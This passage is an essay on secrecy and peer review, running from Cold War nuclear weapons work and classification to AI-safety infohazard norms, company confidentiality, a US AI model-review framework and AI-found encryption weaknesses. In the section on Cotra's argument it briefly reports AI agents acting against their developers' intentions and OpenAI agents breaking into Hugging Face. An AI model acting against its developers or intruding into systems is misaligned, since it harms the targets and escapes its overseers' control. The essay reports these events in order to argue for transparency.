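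Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves. If both get the same answer from different assumptions, they tend to trust it, and if they don't, they look for the reason. Since 2003 the law has also required "red teams" to attack a design team's assumptions. Under a scheme that began in 2008, each laboratory's director can have a team at the other laboratory assess his weapons with its own tools and report directly to him.

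The National Academies' committee judged these reviews healthy on the whole, though the laboratories supplied the counts of reviews, and those counts don't show how many errors were found. The committee also found gaps. In the 2000s two teams competed to design a more reliable warhead, but their experts had no chance to criticise each other's ideas before the formal presentations to officials and the military. The contest left deep resentments, and the committee thought the lack of criticism had made it less valuable. Some observers worried that the laboratories were growing too alike, as staff moved between them and officials encouraged them to share codes. Los Alamos and Livermore also had no written guidance for most of their reviews, which may encourage defenders of informal norms.

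### Secret journals, outside advisers and Congress

Researchers who have no rival laboratory can at least publish to one another. In 2013 American intelligence agencies created a classified journal of cybersecurity research. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity* explains that the journal was needed because scientists who do classified work can't take full advantage of ordinary peer review. The NSA released partly redacted tables of contents for the first three volumes on request, but outsiders can't tell how good the referees are.

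Some of the cleared advisers who review secret work have careers outside it. The best known are the members of JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government on secret work since 1960. In 2006 JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on ageing plutonium and concluded that the cores of most American warheads would last at least a century, which weakened the case for a large new factory to make replacements.

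Agencies can also get rid of advisers. In 2019 the Pentagon cancelled JASON's contract, although the NNSA kept the group going. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* reports that the Navy abolished its own 73-year-old scientific committee in the same season without publishing a justification.

Congress can question both the people who do secret weapons work and the people who review it. *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (House Armed Services Committee, 2016) is the public record of a January 2016 hearing at which a House subcommittee heard from the two co-chairs of the National Academies' committee. Colleagues had reviewed the weapons work, the committee had reviewed that peer review, and elected politicians could question the committee. AI safety groups that withhold research have only review by colleagues.

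### What Truman didn't know

These arrangements fail if the people who need a fact don't get it. After Hiroshima, President Truman came to see the atomic bomb as a terror weapon of last resort and generally avoided discussing its use. According to *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, which draws here on the historian David Rosenberg, neither Truman nor his top officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission knew how many bombs the country had.

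Truman did not learn the number of bombs until April 1947, when the commission's chairman told him. There were probably no more than a dozen, none of them assembled, and Truman was visibly shocked. American policy towards the Soviet Union had been relying on an arsenal that barely existed. The congressional committee that oversaw the commission had a legal right to the figure, but for some time its members preferred not to hear it because they feared leaking it. This made a leak less likely, but it also meant that nobody who knew the plans could compare them with the number.

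Under President Eisenhower, hardly anyone could check Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers. The command planned to use nearly all its weapons in a first strike, and by 1960 the country had about 18,000 nuclear weapons. The planners left out many known effects of nuclear explosions, and nobody had given them war aims they could use to work out how many bombs would be enough. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, found problems with the strategy. But the command didn't share what it knew about Soviet forces, so it could confidently dismiss their criticisms.

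In November 1960 Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to look at the new national war plan. One of Kistiakowsky's aides reportedly found that it assigned a Soviet city about the size of Hiroshima four bombs with a combined power some five hundred times that of the bomb dropped there in 1945. A few outsiders with the right clearances found this in one visit.

*Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* blames secrecy and taboo for these mistakes. Rivalry between the armed services was probably just as important. Curtis LeMay, who led the command for most of the 1950s, was powerful enough that he could have ignored even critics with full access to the secrets, though secrecy made critics easier to ignore. The post recommends that people in secretive communities press their ideas on one another, and that everyone know exactly where the secrecy stops. AI safety groups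 could follow both recommendations without publishing anything.

### Too many secrets

Officials also make errors harder to find when they classify documents that need no protection, because fewer people can then read them. In 2015 officials made 53,425 new decisions to classify information, and staff then marked 52.8 million documents because they repeated information that was already secret. Galison estimates in *Removing Knowledge* that classified papers at least 25 years old and of historical value alone came to about 1.6 billion pages.

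*Security Classification of Information*, a study of the classification system, lists bad decisions among its drawbacks, along with the expense of guards and safes, because officials sometimes decide without information that others have withheld. Some scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia said that they had dropped out of mainstream research after taking up classified work, and some academics refused to send them early copies of papers.

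### Kantrowitz's cherished errors

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argues that secrecy especially protects "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for the sake of prestige, politics or money. He contrasts these with ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful. Scientists working openly fight over cherished errors in meetings and journals, but in a secret project, he argues, the fight becomes political and the stronger side wins.

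One example is Excalibur, a Livermore design for an X-ray laser that would draw its power from a nuclear explosion and destroy enemy missiles. Hoke reports in *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath* that an underground test in December 1983 met its immediate aims but led to controversy. Within days Edward Teller, Livermore's most famous physicist, wrote to the White House science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons programme, drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director wouldn't let him send it. Physicists at Los Alamos later argued that the test's instruments had exaggerated the beam's brightness. Rivalry between the laboratories thus caught the error in the instruments, but politicians held on to their mistaken beliefs about the laser for years.

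Kantrowitz accepts that secrecy can work in an emergency. Scientists recruited in the Second World War brought the habits of open science with them, and the war ended before they could lose those habits. In a long peacetime rivalry, he thinks, people learn to use secrecy to get ahead or to hide failure, and the organisation decays. He proposes funding small open research programmes alongside the secret ones. He turns Inman's complaint about academic cryptographers into an argument for them. If a few academics could find weaknesses that a foreign government's secret experts had missed, he suggests, they might also find what the NSA had missed.

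*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that Kantrowitz's essay has few examples and fewer sources. It also objects that private companies develop most of their products in secret and don't seem to deteriorate. A sceptic commented that the NSA and the big defence contractors did not look dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. He accepted that secrecy does harm but saw no proof that the harm grows over time. The post's author agreed that this was probably the main uncertainty, and said that Kantrowitz's account needed testing against big successes by institutions with a long history of secret research.

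GCHQ's invention of public-key cryptography looks like a success for secret research. The agency had worked in secret for half a century by then, so the decay that Kantrowitz attributes to secrecy is at least not inevitable. But GCHQ did little with the idea, which fits his view better. The safest conclusion is that secret institutions can still have good ideas but are bad at recognizing which ones are good.

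### How strong norms can go wrong

Small groups with infohazard norms have no equivalent of Livermore or a subcommittee to find their errors. The fullest account of what happens in such groups comes from an alignment researcher who supported the norms when he entered the field but had turned against them by 2023. His account is personal testimony and gives no names or counts. He doesn't want to abolish secrecy, and agrees that someone who finds a way to train models a hundred times faster should generally keep quiet about it.

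His main complaint is that secrecy cuts off feedback. If a researcher withholds an idea, nobody can point out that it has an obvious flaw or that someone tried it years ago. An untested idea in machine learning is probably a bad one, and researchers often don't test the ideas they withhold, because the experiments are tedious and a safety researcher may not want to do work that makes AI more powerful.

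Authors who have decided not to pursue an idea overrate how new it is, because a proper literature search is hard work and seems pointless to them. One person was told several times about supposedly dangerous ideas that he recognised from papers that had been public for years and had reported mixed results. Gaps in the literature are also misleading. Journals seldom print failures, so several doctoral students may already have failed with an approach that nobody seems to have tried.

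He thinks the norms also rest on a false picture of progress, in which one genius will solve alignment and everyone else matters little. He objects to the usual remedy, a trusted circle that sees all the secrets, for the same reason. He argues that such a circle would soon have more requests than it could judge, and that most future insights will come from people who aren't in it yet. His example is Einstein, a patent clerk who would have had a much harder time discovering relativity if the leading professors had kept their work secret.

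Secrecy also slows down the people it is supposed to help. Colleagues can't discuss projects they aren't allowed to mention, and ideas that others could have built on are forgotten. He says that some people even hesitated to share published papers. Refusing to tell fellow alignment researchers something also insults them by implying that they might misuse it, which is a poor start for a field that may only succeed by cooperating.

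The social effects may be worse. People who say they have a dangerous idea are implicitly claiming to be both brilliant and conscientious, and they don't lose face if the idea is worthless, because nobody finds out. He compares this to a market in which no one can bet against a stock, so its price stays too high. Inside an organisation, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank. Leaders can defend a decision by saying the reasons are too dangerous to share, and members may stop asking for them. He mostly assumes good faith, but points out that a cynical leader could use the same secrecy rules to keep staff apart or threaten a whistleblower.

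Some of this fits other evidence. MIRI overrated an idea's power when it became alarmed over logical induction, and Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI describes colleagues who couldn't ask one another about their work. But he doesn't discuss a bias in his sample. People presumably showed him the ideas they were least afraid to share, which may well have been the dull ones.

His own standard for calling an idea an infohazard is strict. He wants strong evidence that it advances AI more than a typical paper at a leading conference does, that it works on real systems at scale, that the field doesn't already know it, and that it has no particular value for safety. The demand for proof at scale is hard to accept, because someone would have to build the dangerous thing before they could justify keeping it secret, and few safety groups could afford to. A literature search and one small experiment would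 cost far less and would catch many of the embarrassing cases he describes.

### A similar complaint from biosecurity

Effective altruists working to prevent engineered pandemics have a better reason for secrecy than most AI researchers, because a detailed description of a dangerous virus can tell someone how to make it. But one of them has complained that secrecy was harming the group's judgement.

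She wrote that senior people disagree about what counts as an infohazard and can't easily explain their thresholds to newcomers without giving hazardous examples. She said that Open Philanthropy, the main funder, was especially cautious and in effect controlled all efforts to bring in new people, but had too few staff hours to teach anyone how it reasoned. Newcomers therefore deferred. One researcher told her that junior people had settled on a short list of approved projects, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light, and hardly looked at anything else.

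The problem with deference is clearest in spending decisions. Respirators for 80 million people, 1 per cent of the world's population, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They would last about five years, so the cost would be $8 billion a year before storage. A government considering this will want to know which disease the respirators are for and whether they would stop it, but advocates don't want to discuss those details.

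She suggested a manual, a hotline for people who aren't sure whether they can share something, and a closed online forum. All three would help AI researchers too. A grantmaker in the field answered that infohazards explain only part of the silence, because writing things up also takes time and funders worry about donors and public relations. This means that some of what looks like caution about pandemics is ordinary reticence.

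### Friends slow down more than rivals

Another critic, who had spent much of his career around people who keep secrets, told LessWrong members that the AI risk community had an unrealistic and sometimes romanticised view of secrecy. In his experience, nobody keeps an interesting secret forever, and an organisation can at best control how fast it spreads.

He thought MIRI's policy would slow the wrong people, because its allies would get its ideas late, through rumour and negotiation. If an idea reached a large hostile institution, the institution could announce it to its whole staff and keep its own improvements secret. He thought the safety community's one advantage was that it could take up new ideas quickly, and that secrecy would remove this advantage.

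Another member replied that Apple keeps secrets well, and that withholding an idea still slows the many researchers who have no spies. The critic answered that Apple has clear boundaries, needs only two or three years of secrecy, and has rivals who would risk dismissal or prosecution if they used what they stole. The critic seems right about Apple, but he was mainly thinking of governments that had already taken an interest, and a hostile government may never notice an obscure research group.

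### What privacy is good for

Defenders of withholding reply that people need privacy to come up with ideas in the first place. MIRI argued in 2018 that researchers who must worry about where an idea could lead will shy away from having it. If they look only for ideas that are safe to share with everybody, they rule out many that are probably safe, and the best ideas may be among those. MIRI's nondisclosure policy was meant to spare researchers that worry.

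Soares used two examples from mathematics to illustrate how an alignment insight might or might not speed up AI. Interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors by calculating upper and lower limits for each result, makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster. If alignment research turns out to be like interval arithmetic, he wrote, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort photographs by itself, but it was central to how people discovered the methods that can. He was much less sure about publishing insights of that kind.

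This is a good argument for privacy when people are coming up with ideas, but it has much less to do with finding out which ideas are wrong. A group could develop ideas in private and then show them to critics, as many scientists do when they talk freely over lunch and later send a paper to a hostile referee. MIRI's policy let an idea stay at the private stage indefinitely.

Defenders can also point out that much alignment work is public. In the week that MIRI announced the policy, its newsletter listed new posts on decision theory and on whether people could correct an AI system's mistakes. MIRI also promised a paper by Evan Hubinger and others on what it called the inner alignment problem, roughly that training may give a system goals its makers didn't intend. The paper came out in 2019, became one of the most discussed in the field, and drew plenty of critics. Soares recommended three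 other safety teams, at Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind, all of which published. So the field gets a lot of scrutiny, but the withheld work benefits little from it, because a critic who finds a mistake in a public paper learns little about the quality of the private files.

Selective disclosure is a compromise between secrecy and publication. A sceptical reply to *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* proposed releasing information in whatever way most helps well-meaning people relative to dangerous ones. Often that would mean publishing it, since there may be no dangerous people or they may already know, and otherwise it would mean telling a chosen few. The rule is sensible, but those applying it will be tempted to choose readers who already agree with them. A group that wants its errors found should include at least one person who thinks its whole approach is mistaken.

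### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

By September 2026 the argument had moved from private ideas to systems that companies had already built. AI agents had repeatedly acted against their developers' intentions, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders can't yet do much by "verifying" companies' claims, because they are too vague to be true or false. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, and to publish as much of it as they can.

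She gives three reasons. Companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what they publish, since private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Publication also brings in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but would gain much less than the companies' employees from going faster. Finally, it lets everyone judge the evaluators, since nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one if both release only a verdict.

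Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and investigates incidents, so she is asking for scrutiny of her own employer. METR's history supports her request. METR has said that nobody should treat its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit, partly because it was all done under nondisclosure agreements. When METR later reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it had to take many of the company's claims on trust, and it warned that its methods would fail if a developer tried to game the review.

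Cotra accepts that investigators will have to leave some things out to protect companies' intellectual property. METR reported on an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The report described METR's methods but not its prompts or code. Even so, Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Readers don't have to rely on METR's judgement, though they still have to trust that it isn't lying.

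Her argument threatens infohazard norms much less than it may seem to, because evidence that something is dangerous is usually different from instructions for making it. An incident report can describe what the agents did and how often, but leave out the code that let them in. A researcher who finds a way to train models with less computing power could publish how much it saved, and on which tests, without publishing the method. If a norm covers only the method, outsiders can still examine some of the evidence.

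The distinction is least useful when the secret is that something can be done at all, as it was at GCHQ. It is also less useful when a sceptic wants to repeat the experiment. Repeating a safety test on another company's model does little harm, but repeating a dangerous training run requires the recipe, and only confidential outside readers could safely check such a run.

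## Company and government secrecy about AI

Companies now hold most of the knowledge of how to train large AI models, and a comparison between a state and a few researchers in Berkeley leaves them out. Neither classification nor the infohazard norms of a small research community describes how OpenAI or Anthropic keeps a training method from its rivals. By the end of 2026 the United States government was also keeping secrets about AI, including some that companies had brought to it.

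### What companies keep secret, and why

Company confidentiality means that a company keeps information from outsiders because it owns the information and would lose something if they had it. Companies rely on nondisclosure agreements and trade secret law. In the United States, information can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. The information doesn't have to be dangerous, and it can even be the knowledge that an expensive approach fails, since a rival may waste a year finding that out.

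| | Classification | Infohazard norm | Company confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Laws and officials | The researcher's or organisation's own judgement | Ownership and signed contracts |
| Motive | National security | Fear of speeding up dangerous AI | Commercial advantage, sometimes with safety |
| Sanction | Prison, loss of a clearance | Loss of reputation, sometimes dismissal | Dismissal, a lawsuit, prison for theft |
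| Release | An official declassifies it | Someone decides that it is safe | The company decides that it pays, or a rival finds it |

Trade secret law lets a company sue an engineer who takes its method to a competitor, but gives it no claim against a competitor who works out the same method independently. The born-secret doctrine is much stronger because it would bind the second discoverer too.

Company confidentiality and infohazard norms often cover the same ideas. Conjecture's list of likely infohazards begins with a faster way to train neural networks, which a company would also especially want to keep from its competitors. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, and OpenAI didn't need to work it out because both supported withholding the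 same details.

A company's motive for keeping a secret is easier to judge from how it uses the secret. A researcher who withholds a powerful training method out of fear would presumably leave it unused. A company usually trains a model with the method and sells access to the model, which gives customers the capability while keeping the method from competitors. This is safer than releasing the method and the model, because the company can still refuse dangerous requests, but it does little to slow the arrival of powerful AI.

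### A review with unpublished rules

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the NSA to develop a framework for examining new AI models. Developers would give the government access for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that participation is voluntary because an executive order can't create powers that Congress hasn't granted.

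The framework was due in the first week of August. The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to release the details, according to a column in Semafor. It still hadn't released them in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

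The framework may be less voluntary than its description suggests. While officials were working on it, an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. De Mooy infers, plausibly, that the companies probably cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. By contrast, cryptographers who ignored the NSA's voluntary review in the 1980s weren't running a business that the government could shut down.

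De Mooy accepts that the government has good reason to review powerful models and classify some technical findings, but she objects to secrecy about the rules. She points out that export controls have for decades used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, while officials kept their methods of assessment classified. A company could work out whether the rules applied to it without learning how the government made its assessments.

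She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, and to let a model go ahead when the time for review runs out unless officials can cite a legal power to stop it. Developers would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. She also wants to know how officials choose the roughly 100 organisations that get access under the process, using criteria that nobody has published.

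There are reasonable arguments for keeping part of the framework secret. A developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass them, and a list of the attacks that worry the NSA could be useful to attackers. Developers can also exploit a public threshold. De Mooy concedes that a limit based on computing power, such as the 10²⁶ operations in some American proposals, is easy to stay under, and that further training can make a model more capable without crossing it. But these arguments don't justify hiding a deadline or an appeals procedure, because knowing those wouldn't help a developer cheat on the tests.

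The White House doesn't seem to have given a detailed public explanation for the secrecy. Semafor's columnist suggested that the review gives the government a head start on what new models can do in cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. The columnist also doubted that there was much to hide, since nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. If that is right, the secrecy conceals how little the reviewers can determine, which the public has more reason to know than the test questions.

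The government had also been publishing assessments of AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public reports, De Mooy writes. Government reviewers could have served as the confidential outside readers that secret work needs, but their reviews don't help anyone else if they never publish their conclusions. Even an announcement that a model had completed the review would provide no information about its safety if every model that enters the review completes it.

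In December the administration was working on a separate voluntary accord with six technology companies. CNA (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent committee of each board meet by that date to review compliance. This would make more people inside the companies able to find problems, though each company will choose and pay its own auditor. The milestones don't include publishing what the auditors find.

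### Could an AI model produce a born secret?

Suppose a chatbot combines published physics papers to derive a correct detail of warhead design that no one without a security clearance has known. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject, regardless of who produced it. Read literally, the Act makes the detail secret as soon as it appears on the screen, even though neither the user nor the company has a clearance.

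The law would be hard to apply to such a case. Chatbots also produce wrong designs that look convincing, and often only someone with access to secret information could tell them from correct ones. Criminal penalties depend on what a person knew or intended. A court is unlikely to find that a chatbot intended to injure the United States, so a prosecutor would have to charge the user who asked for the design, or the company if it kept offering the model after learning what it could do. Either could argue that the doctrine violates the right to free speech, a question the courts have never settled.

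The company also has a practical problem, because it has to block dangerous answers without being allowed to see the information it would need to recognise them. Anthropic knew how to build a filter, so it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories and knew what was dangerous. In 2025 they announced a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

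The born-secret rule doesn't cover general AI research. A faster training method isn't data about atomic weapons, nuclear material or nuclear energy, even if Los Alamos later uses it to simulate a warhead. The government can classify AI research that it produces, owns or controls, and it has some power over patents and exports, but it can't treat the whole subject as secret without a new law.

A law making AI information secret as a category would be very hard to write. When Congress first did this for nuclear information, in 1946, the government had just run the bomb project and still owned the plants. Knowledge about AI is already spread across companies, universities and public websites in many countries. A definition broad enough to cover the next dangerous idea would also cover thousands of ordinary papers a year. A narrow definition would have to describe the idea in advance, which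 legislators couldn't do, and if they could, anyone could learn where to look by reading the statute.

### Two discoveries about encryption

Cryptography has no born-secret rule either, so in 2026 companies that found weaknesses in encryption had to decide what to do about them. News reports at the end of that year covered two separate discoveries that are easy to confuse.

Anthropic published the first on 30 November. Its unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the older methods that protect the internet. Anthropic had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government. Three researchers who had reviewed the work told NPR that the attack was completely impractical because it would require a machine with more atoms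 than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

Anthropic had done something similar in July. Its *Frontier Red Team* page describes how the company's Mythos model spent 60 hours on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review, and found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Publication made sense because HAWK was still a candidate for a standard, so its designers could respond before the government asked anyone to rely on HAWK.

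The second discovery is still secret. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. It did not name the companies or the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The NSA and two other agencies said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A US official said that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

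The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use. His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms and said that questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details weren't public, were "for NSA".

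The Financial Times has since attributed the private discoveries to OpenAI and Anthropic, citing unnamed sources. According to Clubic's *L'IA menace-t-elle nos systèmes de chiffrement ?*, two of the newspaper's sources said that RSA-2048, a widely used version of the method Cocks found at GCHQ, was not compromised. Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption* quotes more alarming advice from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method, is affected. Prince said he had been briefed and couldn't give all the details. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since his advice may have been a precaution.

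### Who decided to keep quiet

OpenAI had already restricted its own researchers in mid-November, when its chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told them to stop using the company's models on mathematical problems that could break encryption, because a breakthrough might "melt the internet". The Free Press Journal relayed this account from The Information in *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. OpenAI reportedly moved the work to a "need to know" basis rather than ending it. This is effectively an infohazard norm, except that the request for secrecy comes from the researchers' employer.

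The NSA may have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times story summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Under the reported request, any further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal stresses that the story rested on unnamed sources in a single outlet, and that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied it. Clubic says the Financial Times confirms the story, but nobody has confirmed it on the record.

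The NSA reportedly made the request some weeks before the story appeared, so the request could have come before or after Chen's instruction. OpenAI may have acted on its own judgement or because the agency had asked it to. It is also unclear whether the companies could have published the discovery. Outsiders know that somebody withheld a real weakness in encryption, but not who made the final decision.

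### The cryptographers' old problem

A person who finds a weakness in a widely used cipher can't explain it to users without also explaining it to attackers. IBM and the NSA faced this problem in the 1970s and kept differential cryptanalysis secret, which left other designers' ciphers vulnerable. In 2026 the agencies withheld the method but announced that a weakness existed and told people how to respond. This is a clear improvement, because a bank can replace its encryption without understanding the attack.

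The replacement will take years. Britain's timetable calls for the highest-priority systems to change over by the end of 2030. If five other groups could find the same weakness, the simple model of rediscovery implies that the secret would last four years on average only if each group would need twenty years working alone. That is hard to believe when an AI model can improve the best attack on a new signature scheme in 60 hours. The warning also gives other researchers a reason to look, and they can infer from Prince's advice where to start. Some of them can run OpenAI's downloadable models on their own computers, and The Free Press Journal notes that they can choose whether to report a flaw privately or post it.

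The best argument for withholding the method anyway is that upgrading can't protect messages somebody has already copied. The NSA said adversaries were collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (Arab News, *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*). Many of those messages become less sensitive with age, so delaying decryption by even a year or two has some value.

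Accepting the warning also means trusting the NSA, which probably planted a back door in an earlier standard. The agency has more support this time. Whitehouse called the discovery valid, and eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, publicly backed the advice to upgrade. But the British heard about the discovery from the Americans, and some of the companies learned of it from a briefing. If they relied on what they were told instead of checking the mathematics, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent checks would be.

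Users don't have to settle this before acting. After Anthropic published its results, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new group of academic cryptographers, recommended hybrids, which combine methods based on different kinds of mathematics. In a well-designed hybrid, an attacker has to break both methods to read a message. A company that doubts the NSA's motives can therefore add a new method and keep the old one. Few secret claims about AI risk allow such a simple precaution. For example, if a training method is dangerous, adding a second method doesn't remove the danger.

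In March, Google had shown another way to support a secret claim. It estimated the resources a quantum computer would need for an attack relevant to cryptocurrencies, but withheld the circuits, which give the detailed sequence of operations. Instead, it published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the secret behind it. sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) quotes Google's explanation that third parties could verify its estimates without seeing the details of the attack. This is much stronger evidence than a hash, which proves only that a file existed. No such proof seems to have appeared for the discovery behind the NSA's warning. One might be harder to produce for a looser mathematical argument, and it wouldn't help if the agencies wanted to hide which algorithm was weak.

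If OpenAI and Anthropic pause their research on breaking cryptography, they will stop finding weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service may already know about. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because only that would make us trust it more. A small team working with the NSA could keep looking for weaknesses, but academic cryptographers wouldn't be able to check what it found.

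The reported arrangement also goes further than the voluntary review of 1981, which covered finished papers and let authors appeal. The 2026 request reportedly covered the research itself, and no public account mentions a way to appeal.

Having a special team do the next piece of work in close coordination with the NSA could also turn a company's confidential research into a state secret without Congress passing a law. Officials could more easily argue that the government controls the results, or that the team produced them on its behalf, and so classify them.
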